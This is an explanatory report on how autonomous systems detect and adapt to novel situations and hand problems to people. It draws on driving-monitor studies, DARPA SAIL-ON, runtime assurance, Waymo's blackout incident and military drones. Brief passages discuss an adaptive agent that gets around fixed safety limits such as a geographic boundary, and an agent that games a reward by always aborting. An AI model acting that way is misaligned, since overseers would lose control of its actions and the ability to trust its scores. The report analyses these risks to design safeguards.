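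Brusnicki and colleagues then trained a small model, which can run without a connection to a data centre, to detect anomalies in one step. It found 90.8% of the anomalies in real driving pictures and classified 93.8% of all the pictures correctly. Half of the test pictures were anomalous, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal ones. At these rates, the patrol robot's 10,000 encounters would produce about 91 real alarms and 317 false ones. This is better than the detector in the base-rate example, but more than three-quarters of the alarms would still be false.

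An odd scene matters only if the machine reacts wrongly to it. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model to predict, from the first part of a video, whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait. A second step compares this prediction with what the car did. If the model predicts that the car should continue past a stop sign on a billboard, but the car brakes to a halt, the monitor raises an alarm.

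The test used 235 short AI-generated videos, 110 of which showed a wrong reaction. The monitor detected 85 of these, while the same model judging each video in one step detected 59. On the 125 normal videos, the monitor raised 15 false alarms, compared with 9 for the one-step method. In a variant of the test, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. Ignoring a real hazard is usually the worse error, on a road or a battlefield. The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per video on a data-centre chip, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres. This makes the monitor too slow to prevent a crash, though it is useful for reviewing a mission afterwards.

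Two other studies suggest that these models need careful calibration before use. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two models judged simulated driving in scenarios they had not seen. Their own answers identified only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe cases. The researchers then trained a small add-on to read the models' internal features and set its threshold using similar examples with known outcomes, which raised the shares to 89.6% and 88.4%. Compared with calibration alone, the add-on cut the false alarm rate by 43.8 and 54.5 percentage points. The statistical guarantee behind such thresholds depends on the examples being interchangeable with later cases. Successive video frames already violate this assumption, and an enemy would violate it much more severely.

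*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tested monitors on a robot that closes the lids of a box. The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts under familiar conditions but only 41% under unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o described videos of the robot fairly well, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro often mistook closed lids for open ones. All three models are about two years old, so current ones would very probably do better.

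None of these tests had an opponent, but general knowledge should help against some of the tricks that work in war. A model with general knowledge of cardboard boxes could flag one approaching a guarded position as abnormal, which the Squad X detector failed to do. It could also read a mission log and flag that a missile with a supposed range of 50 km had hit something at 52 km. However, *C*, the expected context, comes largely from peacetime. A burnt-out bus across a road or a family living in a cellar is abnormal compared with most of the model's training images, but ordinary near a front line. Without examples from that front, the model would probably raise many alarms about ordinary wartime conditions.

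## Adapting to a new situation during operation

An alarm after the first jet was lost in Scenario Zero would save the second only if the agent then chose a better route or called off the mission. To do that, it has to work out what changed, which researchers call characterisation, and recover its performance under the new conditions. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tried to build agents that could do this with little or no human help.

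### Hidden changes in the middle of a game

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised research in which the people who built a system also invented the surprises it had to handle. SAIL-ON gave these jobs to different teams. Some wrote software that generates changes in a game or another setting, others built agents, and a government team checked the agents independently. DARPA planned 42 months of work, from October 2019 to March 2023. In the last year, the government team was to test the agents on a military application.

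One of the settings was Monopoly, for which the evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 changes to the game, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). In each trial, an agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. At some point the evaluators changed the game without telling the agent, for instance by adding dice or reordering the board, and kept the change for the remaining games. The agent had to signal once it was confident that something had changed.

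*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives interim results for one agent. The table shows the agent's scores for the hardest version of each kind of change.

| Hidden change | Changes detected | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New kinds of thing | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed properties of known things | 75% | 62% | 46% |
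| Changed representation of the game | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected only a third of the changes in representation, but it won more often in those games than in the normal game. It detected almost half of the new kinds of thing, but its win rate in those games fell to 29%, little better than the 25% expected among four equal players. Detecting more changes would not necessarily have helped it win.

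SAIL-ON scored detection and recovery separately. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. Evaluators also count how many tasks the agent needs to detect the change. For recovery, *NovPhy*, the set of altered physics puzzles, uses the average

*A* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of trials in which the agent solves the *i*th task after the change. Suppose there are 40 such tasks. An agent that fails the first two and solves the rest scores 95%, and one that fails the first 20 scores 50%. Both score 100% on the last 20 tasks alone, so a test that looked only at final performance would rate them equally.

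### What Scenario Zero rewards

In Scenario Zero, the agent gets 1 point if it destroys the ammunition store without losses, half a point if it aborts without losses, and nothing if it runs out of time or loses aircraft without destroying the store. Chadwick and colleagues treat an abort as a sign that the agent detected the change but understood it only well enough to justify giving up. They do not say what an agent scores if it destroys the store but loses the jet.

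Half a point for aborting encourages an agent to continue whenever its chance of winning exceeds 50%. A commander may want it to be much more careful. If losing the jet is ten times as bad as destroying the store is good, and aborting counts as zero, continuing makes sense only if

*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, which gives *p* > 91%.

The scoring also gives credit to an agent that aborts every mission without assessing the situation. Each abort counts as an accurate detection, and the agent averages half a point, the same as one that wins half its missions and loses a jet in the others. Testers can identify such an agent by including missions in which nothing has changed.

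The results of SAIL-ON's final military evaluation are hard to find, and DARPA's page on the programme gives no scores. The closest thing to a military demonstration is *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023), which takes an agent called HYDRA from games such as Angry Birds to a realistic military simulator and reports that it handled novelty there. This is encouraging, but a result in simulation is far from evidence of adaptation in combat.

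### Repairing a model

HYDRA keeps an explicit model of its world, written in a planning language that can describe both separate actions and continuous motion. Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, explain that it compares its expectations with what happens and searches for changes to the model that remove the difference. In Scenario Zero, such an agent might work like this:

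1. The model lists the launchers' positions, a missile range of 50 km and rules for how jets and missiles move. A planner uses it to choose a route 52 km from a launcher and predicts that the jet will survive.
2. The agent flies the route and records what happens.
3. It measures how far the record differs from the prediction. It ignores small differences as noise, but a lost jet is a large one.
4. It tries out changes to the model, such as a longer range or an extra launcher, and simulates the mission again with each. It keeps the change that best reproduces the record, with a preference for small changes.
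5. It plans the next mission with the repaired model.

A system can adapt to a new situation after a single failure. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern et al., 2023) reports that its method of repairing models deals with one class of novelties very quickly, and that people can understand the repairs. For example, an officer could see that the system had changed a missile's range in its model from 50 to 55 km, and disagree with the change.

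But the agent can rarely tell from one lost jet which repair is right. A hit at 52 km shows that the range is at least 52 km, if the launcher is the one the agent knows about. Suppose the true range is 60 km, every missile within range hits, and the agent always makes the smallest repair and then flies 1 km further out. It loses jets at 52, 53 and so on up to 60 km, nine in all. If it instead moves out by 1, 2, 4 and then 8 km, it loses four. A larger margin saves jets but may rule out missions that were possible. And if the missile came from a hidden launcher, staying further from the known one may not help.

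The search is also limited to changes that the model's language can express. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), another SAIL-ON system, addresses this by writing small programs as hypotheses about how the world now works and weighting them by probability. It aims to characterise a change rapidly from few observations. Such a system still needs basic terms to build its programs from, though it can combine them in ways that nobody listed in advance.

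### Retraining a policy

A learned policy is a network that turns observations into probabilities for each possible action. It has no line for missile range that anyone could repair, so the agent adapts by continuing to train. It acts, receives a reward and adjusts its weights *θ*. In the simplest version,

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* (*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, *b* is the usual reward and *α* sets the size of the adjustment. Actions that lead to more reward than usual become more likely, and others less likely.

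The agent has to try the right action before training can reinforce it. If earlier training has reduced the probability of that action to one in 1,000, the agent will need 1,000 attempts on average to try it once.

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) show in *NovGrid* how slow adaptation can be. Their agent moves around a six-by-six grid with a door and two keys, only one of which opens the door. After 500,000 steps of training, they switched which key opened the door. The agent's performance collapsed and took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before. At its earlier average of some 250 steps per attempt, that would be about 1,200 attempts, whereas a person would simply try the other key.

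The agent had no special method for adapting, and Balloch and colleagues present it as a lower bound for better designs to beat. Still, it used a standard training algorithm that does well on many other tasks.

### Hybrids

A hybrid agent uses a planner where it can and starts learning only when a step fails. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NovelGym* on a task in a Minecraft-like grid, where an agent has to collect materials and make a pogo stick in 13 steps. If an action no longer has the expected effect, the hybrid looks for another way to produce that effect or to reach a later point in the plan. Once it succeeds, the planner takes over again. If a fence surrounds the trees, for example, the hybrid has to learn how to reach the wood but does not have to relearn how to make planks.

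Goel and colleagues compared two hybrid agents with two that retrained their whole policy. One agent of each type had a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. The table shows the number of steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over ten runs.

| Change | Hybrid | Hybrid with curiosity | Retrained policy | Retrained policy with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
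| Trees need an axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| Trader deals only from one square further away | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fence around the trees | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| Crafting table on fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |

All four agents eventually succeeded in at least 92% of attempts. The hybrid adapted to the fence more than ten times as fast as the retrained policy. But when the crafting table was on fire, the plain retrained policy needed half as many steps as either hybrid, according to Goel and colleagues' own figures, although they write that hybrids were faster for every novelty.

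The fifth change, a chest that contained all the ingredients, was helpful, but the hybrids ignored it because they start learning only when something goes wrong. A military hybrid could likewise keep flying a long detour around a launcher that the enemy had abandoned.

*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) describes a design in which the learner can also call the planner while still working out how to recover. This should shorten the search, since the learner does not have to rediscover what the planner can already do.

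### People against agents

*NovPhy* compares agents with people on altered levels of Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combines eight changes with five kinds of puzzle. The 47 people, who were not experienced players, had four tasks after each change, while the 11 agents had 40. The seven agents that learned or searched for new solutions were also told when the change began.

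People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first altered task. The best agent that had to detect changes for itself did so in about 45%. The next table shows the share of tasks solved late in the trials, over the last two tasks for people and the last 20 for agents. The adaptive agent is a game-playing network with an extra component for learning about changes.

| Change | People | Ordinary network, no further training | Same network, retrained | Adaptive agent |
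|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| Some objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity points upwards | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Average of all eight changes | 84% | 15% | 19% | 44% |

Ordinary retraining hardly helped within 40 tasks. The adaptive agent did much better and even beat people on the magnetic objects, though it had far more practice than they did. It failed completely when the slingshot moved and almost completely when gravity reversed. It calculated the birds' flight with a supplied program that assumed normal conditions. The agent could not change this program, so it kept aiming for those conditions however well the rest of it learned.

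These agents are several years old and much weaker than current general-purpose models, so the gap between agents and people has surely narrowed. But a fixed component with an outdated assumption would hamper a stronger learner too, unless the learner could bypass or replace that component.

### When the first mistake is fatal

In all these tests, an agent that fails gets another try. At one action per second, 300,000 steps would take a real robot three and a half days, and even the hybrid's 66,400 steps would take 18 hours. The failures along the way matter more than the time. If each attempt under the new conditions has a 10% chance of destroying a jet, the jet has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten attempts and practically no chance of surviving 1,200.

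Armies can avoid some of these losses by practising in simulation. Once an agent has repaired its model of the missile, it can retrain its policy against the new missile in a simulator, which might run 300,000 steps in 30 seconds. But if the repair is wrong, the agent will learn to survive a missile that the enemy doesn't have. An army can also probe the defences with cheap drones before it risks an expensive jet, or share the lesson of each loss with the rest of the fleet. *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, describes the ideal as a system that, like an immune system, gets better at handling adverse events by going through them. A fleet of cheap drones could do this even when drones are lost, as long as some record of the losses gets home, but a single jet can learn only from events it survives.

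Adapting between missions is already more practical than adapting during one. Earlier autonomous ground vehicles often needed weeks of retraining for a new environment, but the software from DARPA's off-road programme RACER can adapt a new model in roughly a day, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. When the software detects something unusual during a drive, it becomes more cautious and adjusts the vehicle's speed and path. Slowing down often helps even if the vehicle cannot identify what it has detected, but it helps less under fire, where a slow vehicle is an easier target.

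### General knowledge instead of trial and error

Large pretrained models may need far fewer attempts, because they have learned from text that a door may need a different key. The September 2026 study by Singh and colleagues is a good test of this. They secretly changed one condition in computer tasks. They recorded a successful solution and identified something it assumed, such as a folder being writable. They then broke that assumption and kept the altered task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked.

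On one set of tasks, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89% of the originals and 74% of the altered versions. The three models that adapted best took only 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average on the altered tasks, where a turn is one round of reasoning, action and result. These tasks differ too much from a grid with two keys for an exact comparison, but recovering within a couple of extra turns is clearly different in kind from needing 300,000 extra steps.

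Skill at the original tasks was a poor predictor of this ability. GPT-5.4-mini solved 95% of the originals, more than DeepSeek did, but only 62% of the altered versions. More reasoning raised its score on the altered tasks from 42% at low effort to 62% at high, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Weaker models tended to repeat what had just failed.

Training can improve adaptation if it includes altered versions of the same tasks. Ordinary training raised a small model's score on original tasks from 36% to 57%, but its score on altered tasks only from 7% to 11%. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, the model solved 29% of altered tasks it had never seen. Having it also label each action as, for example, "inspect", "diagnose" or "revise" raised this to 38%. An army could apply this method by storing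 two versions of each mission in its scenario database, one normal and one in which an assumption fails.

The method somewhat overstates the models' ability, since Singh and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. A failed command on a computer usually wastes only a few seconds, but a jet that fails in its approach to a missile launcher is lost.

Robots and vehicles must also respond in time. Brusnicki et al. and Adejumo et al. tested whether their driving monitors could detect problems, but not whether a car could recover by itself. One of these monitors needed 47 seconds per video, which would be fine for a drone waiting at a safe distance but useless for one with a missile two seconds away. A fast controller therefore has to keep the machine safe while the slower model analyses what has happened. After a hit at 52 km, a current model could probably list a longer-range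 missile, a hidden launcher and a navigation error as possible explanations, and suggest a route that is safe under all three.

### Is it still the machine that was tested?

A system that changes its own behaviour in the field is no longer the system that the testers approved. Each new version starts without a test record, so an agent that updates itself after every mission never has more than one mission of evidence for any version. A hundred drones that learn separately also become a hundred different systems, and after a bad strike investigators would have to work out which version of the software was running. The enemy can also influence the learning, for example by holding fire until the aircraft have learned to fly closer.

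Freezing the software does not keep the old test results valid either. Scenario Zero's agent never changed, but once the missiles improved, its record of successful missions no longer showed how it would perform. The choice is between software that was tested only in other situations and software that has adapted to the new one in an untested way.

Testers can partly avoid this problem by testing the process of adaptation instead of each version it produces. SAIL-ON trials do this by starting the agent from the same state each time and having it adapt to a hidden change. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent trials without dangerous behaviour would put the rate of such behaviour below 1% in similar trials. This limit may not hold in real use, because the enemy chooses the changes and they may differ from those tested.

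Engineers also propose putting fixed safety limits around the part that changes, an approach known as runtime assurance. It needs a simple backup controller that never learns, such as "turn away and climb", and a monitor that checks every action before the machine carries it out. If *x* is the current state and *u* the action that the adaptive part proposes, the monitor allows *u* only if

*f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *S*,

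where *f* predicts the next state and *S* contains every state from which the backup can still keep within the limit. Otherwise the backup takes over. Testers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the prediction, however much the rest of the software changes.

Suppose that a jet must stay at least 55 km from a launcher and is flying straight towards the launcher at 250 metres per second. A turn at three times the force of gravity has a radius of about 2.3 km, so the jet gets that much closer before it stops approaching. If the monitor takes up to a second to react, it has to take over at about 57.5 km. The adaptive part may learn any tactics outside that distance.

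The 55 km limit assumes that the enemy's missiles cannot reach that far. If they reach 60 km, the jet will still be within range even though the monitor works perfectly. Similarly, the fixed flight program in *NovPhy* kept aiming as if gravity were normal. Fixed limits are most dependable when they do not rest on assumptions about the enemy, as with a height above the ground, a geographic boundary or a maximum number of shots. A limit such as "never fire at civilians" depends on how accurately the recognition system identifies civilians.

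The adaptive part must also be unable to change the limits. When Singh and colleagues make a folder read-only, one acceptable solution is for the agent to make it writable again. This is resourceful if the folder was locked by accident, but an agent trained to get around obstacles may treat a geographic boundary as another broken assumption. The monitor should therefore run on separate hardware that the agent cannot modify.

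A compromise is to let a machine tighten its own limits but require people to approve any loosening between missions. After a hit at 52 km, every drone in the fleet could immediately increase its minimum distance to 65 km, even if no one understood the cause. An enemy who discovered this rule could set up decoy launchers until the drones had no permitted route left, and the army would then lose missions rather than aircraft.

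## Handing the problem to a person: evidence from driverless cars

A machine that detects a new situation but can't adapt to it can still hand the problem to a person. Armies publish little about how well this works. Companies that run driverless cars use this method every day on public streets, and regulators can demand some of their records.

Seven of these companies described their procedures in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote in its letter that a truck acts on a remote assistant's suggestion only if it can do so safely.

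### One request from start to finish

Waymo and Motional describe much the same procedure in their letters:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a traffic signal without power. It slows or stops if it can't confidently continue.
2. It sends views from its outside cameras along with a question, or a plan for a person to approve.
3. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right training.
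4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The car drives on, and the agent waits for the next request from any car.

The fifth step can prevent accidents. In one case Waymo filmed, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo says the average time between request and advice is "a matter of seconds". According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

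In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates, so transmission delays are much more dangerous. If video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the person and a command takes 0.3 seconds to return, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 8 metres in those 0.6 seconds, before adding the person's reaction time. At 10 miles per hour it travels 2.7 metres. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort and caps it at 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a fast lane, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

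Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, considers the distinction less important than the companies do. He argues that all robotaxis effectively have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its helper are acceptably safe together.

### When no answer comes

A car also needs a fallback for when nobody answers, usually a minimal risk condition such as a stop at the side of the road. If an Aurora truck gets no response, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car that loses its connection moves to a safe position or stays in one, and the company may send someone to it. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a place to pull over.

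A slow answer is a different problem from a lost connection, because the car may keep waiting where it is. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs in Level 3 of the industry's scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4, where nobody needs to be.

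### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, sometimes after asking a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

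Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the outages without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots. It resumed most service the next day.

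Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.)

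The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

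Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the number of requests. Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo told the city that it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations first, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic.

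Blackouts are not unusual in California. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark signals, and the cars detected them and usually crossed them safely. Adding thousands more dark intersections to a scenario database would therefore probably not have prevented the jam. Waymo had not prepared well enough for a situation in which hundreds of cars ran into the same uncertainty and depended on the same few helpers. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car cannot act on even good advice until the car in front of it moves.

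### When every car asks at once

Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes 30 seconds. The 70 helpers can then clear 140 requests a minute, and the queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than that.

Suppose that 100 requests a minute arrive on an ordinary day. On average, 50 helpers are then busy. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait:

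*P*(wait) = *T* / (*S* + *T*),

where *T* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*) and *S* is the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. Here *N* is the number of helpers and *A* the average number busy. With *N* = 70 and *A* = 50, the chance is about 0.5%, so only one request in 200 has to wait at all. A manager might reasonably conclude that the centre has more staff than it needs.

Now a blackout raises the number of requests to 300 a minute. The backlog grows by 300 − 140 = 160 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

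1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4 minutes.

If requests then fall back to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear. Yet those ten minutes raise the day's average from 100 requests a minute to just 101.4. Staffing based on average demand therefore fails when one surprise affects the whole fleet.

(The backlog can't exceed the number of cars if a waiting car doesn't send a second request. With only the 829 cars from the blackout, the longest wait in this example would be about six minutes. It would be longer if helpers also had to serve other cities or if the questions took more than 30 seconds.)

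The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, as they roughly do when one car meets a fallen branch and another a double-parked van. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses how to staff a support centre when requests arrive in batches. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States, assuming Waymo's 2018 rate of one disengagement per 397 hours and five minutes of help each time. Those operators could not cope if 147,000 vehicles needed help simultaneously. The totals are out of date because driverless cars have improved greatly since 2018, but improved cars can still all need help at the same time.

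Cars that depend on a shared system can also fail together for other reasons. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure", which is too vague to show whether a shortage of helpers played any part.

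The queue calculation does not depend on roads, so it applies directly to war. If an enemy repaints its vehicles overnight, every drone with the same detector may send its operators the same query the next morning, unless the enemy has jammed the link. An enemy can also deliberately create a surge like the one San Francisco's blackout caused by accident, and attack while the operators are working through it.

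### Fewer questions

Waymo could have responded by hiring enough helpers for the worst day. In the example, 300 requests a minute would require at least 150 helpers, about 100 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo has said it improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave the city no numbers.

Waymo's more interesting changes reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so fewer of them need to ask about each dark signal. One person's decision about a region can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. If this cut the example's 300 requests a minute to 130, the same 70 helpers could keep a queue from building up. But a mistaken decision would affect every car in the region instead of one.

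Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. As Waymo describes it, the alert would catch another blackout but might not catch an earthquake that covered the streets with rubble. An alert based on all requests would be more useful in unanticipated situations. According to SFCTA, the company has also introduced a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

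City officials remained sceptical at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices fed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative couldn't commit to that. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

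Some related problems persisted. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026, the month of its California freeway ban, partly because they had trouble with such intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

### What the companies disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often their cars request help and how often the answer changes what a car does. None of them would say, according to his office's report on the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called its figures trade secrets.

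The size of Waymo's staff gives only a loose upper limit on how often agents answer requests from its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents took no breaks, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so this would be about one request every three miles. The real rate is surely lower, but the number of staff doesn't show whether it is one every ten miles or one every thousand.

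Waymo replies that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. A car may send a request even when it can confidently continue, and a "vast majority" of requests are resolved before an agent answers. Some only check whether the car is clean. Counting every request as a failure of autonomy would therefore probably overstate how much human help the system normally needs. But Waymo doesn't put a number on "vast majority". If 95% of a million requests are resolved without an answer, 50,000 still need one, and those are presumably the harder ones. A more informative figure would be how often per thousand miles a car has to wait for a person before it can proceed.

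The companies were more open about transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a person needs several seconds to answer and the car does its own braking. Markey's office regards the longer delay as a safety risk, which it would be if agents drove the cars remotely. In the blackout, the problem was the wait for a free agent. Markey planned legislation on where agents work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting. The reporting rules could fill the largest gap in the evidence, especially if they covered waiting times during surges in requests.

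### One wrong word about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

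This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The information is preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the cause. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so human drivers at the scene did no better than the agent.

The car's first reaction was correct, and asking a person made the outcome worse. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the case casts doubt on those assurances. A car can check some advice with its own sensors, for example by detecting a cyclist in the path an agent suggests. But if it asks for help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little independent evidence for rejecting the answer.

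Engineers could make such errors less dangerous by having the car accept a "yes" from one agent but require two agents to agree on a "no". A wrong "yes" would delay the car behind a parked bus for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" could kill a child. But two agents who see the same poor picture would often make the same mistake, just as the same camouflage can fool several sensors. The second opinion would also double the work for some requests, which would be a problem when many arrive at once. The same asymmetry exists when a weapon system sends a person the question "is this person a civilian?", but the right answer is far less certain.

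### Why people are poor backups

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how automating industrial plants can make the operator's job harder. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the abnormal situations to a person, who is badly placed to deal with them.

One reason is that people can't keep watching a reliable machine for rare faults. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skill, because they learn best by doing the job and seeing the results, and automation takes away that practice. Finally, they need time to understand the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

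Waymo's kind of remote assistance avoids the attention problem, since its agents wait for requests instead of watching the cars. But they may never see a problem that the car fails to detect. They also still have to understand the situation, and they have seconds to judge a street they weren't watching a moment earlier.

Better cars may make the agents' job harder still. According to Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, because its cars had learned to get around them. That presumably leaves agents with fewer and stranger questions, and less practice on easy ones.

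Another risk is that agents will approve plans without checking them. Suppose a car's proposed plan is right in 199 of 200 requests. An agent who approves every plan without looking would be right 99.5% of the time and answer very quickly. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and this agent would score well on both unless reviewers deliberately looked for the rare bad plans.

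Bainbridge recommends artificial help for people who must notice a rare event quickly, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Waymo's new alert for sudden increases in requests is roughly this kind of help. Fatigue rules differ widely between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

None of the seven letters gives the share of answers that were wrong. Companies could measure it by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue, much as airports insert fake images of weapons to test luggage screeners. If each of 70 agents got one such scene an hour, they would produce 1,680 answers a day and reach 3,000 in less than two days. If those 3,000 were all correct, the 3/*n* rule would put the error rate below 0.1%, at least for scenes like those in the test. An army could run the same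 test on its drone operators before a war, and repeat it when they are tired and the queue is long.

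## Human fallback in combat and limits on where a system may act

Waymo's cars request help over a working phone network and can wait for it without coming under fire. In war, the enemy jams radio links, some decisions must be made within seconds, and a machine that stops is easy to hit or capture. The enemy can also deliberately trigger requests for help to create a queue like the one in San Francisco.

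Armies want autonomy largely because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish its mission alone is still useful after losing contact, but it can no longer get help from the pilot, so human fallback is unavailable in the situation that autonomy is mainly meant to handle.

A drone's average link availability can overstate how often a person will be available in difficult cases. The enemy jams most heavily around the things it most wants to protect, and new weapons and camouflage are likely to turn up in the same places. A drone might keep a working link on 60% of all its missions but on only 20% of those that bring a surprise. Nobody would then be available in 80% of the cases that need a person, while a planner using the overall average would expect 40%.

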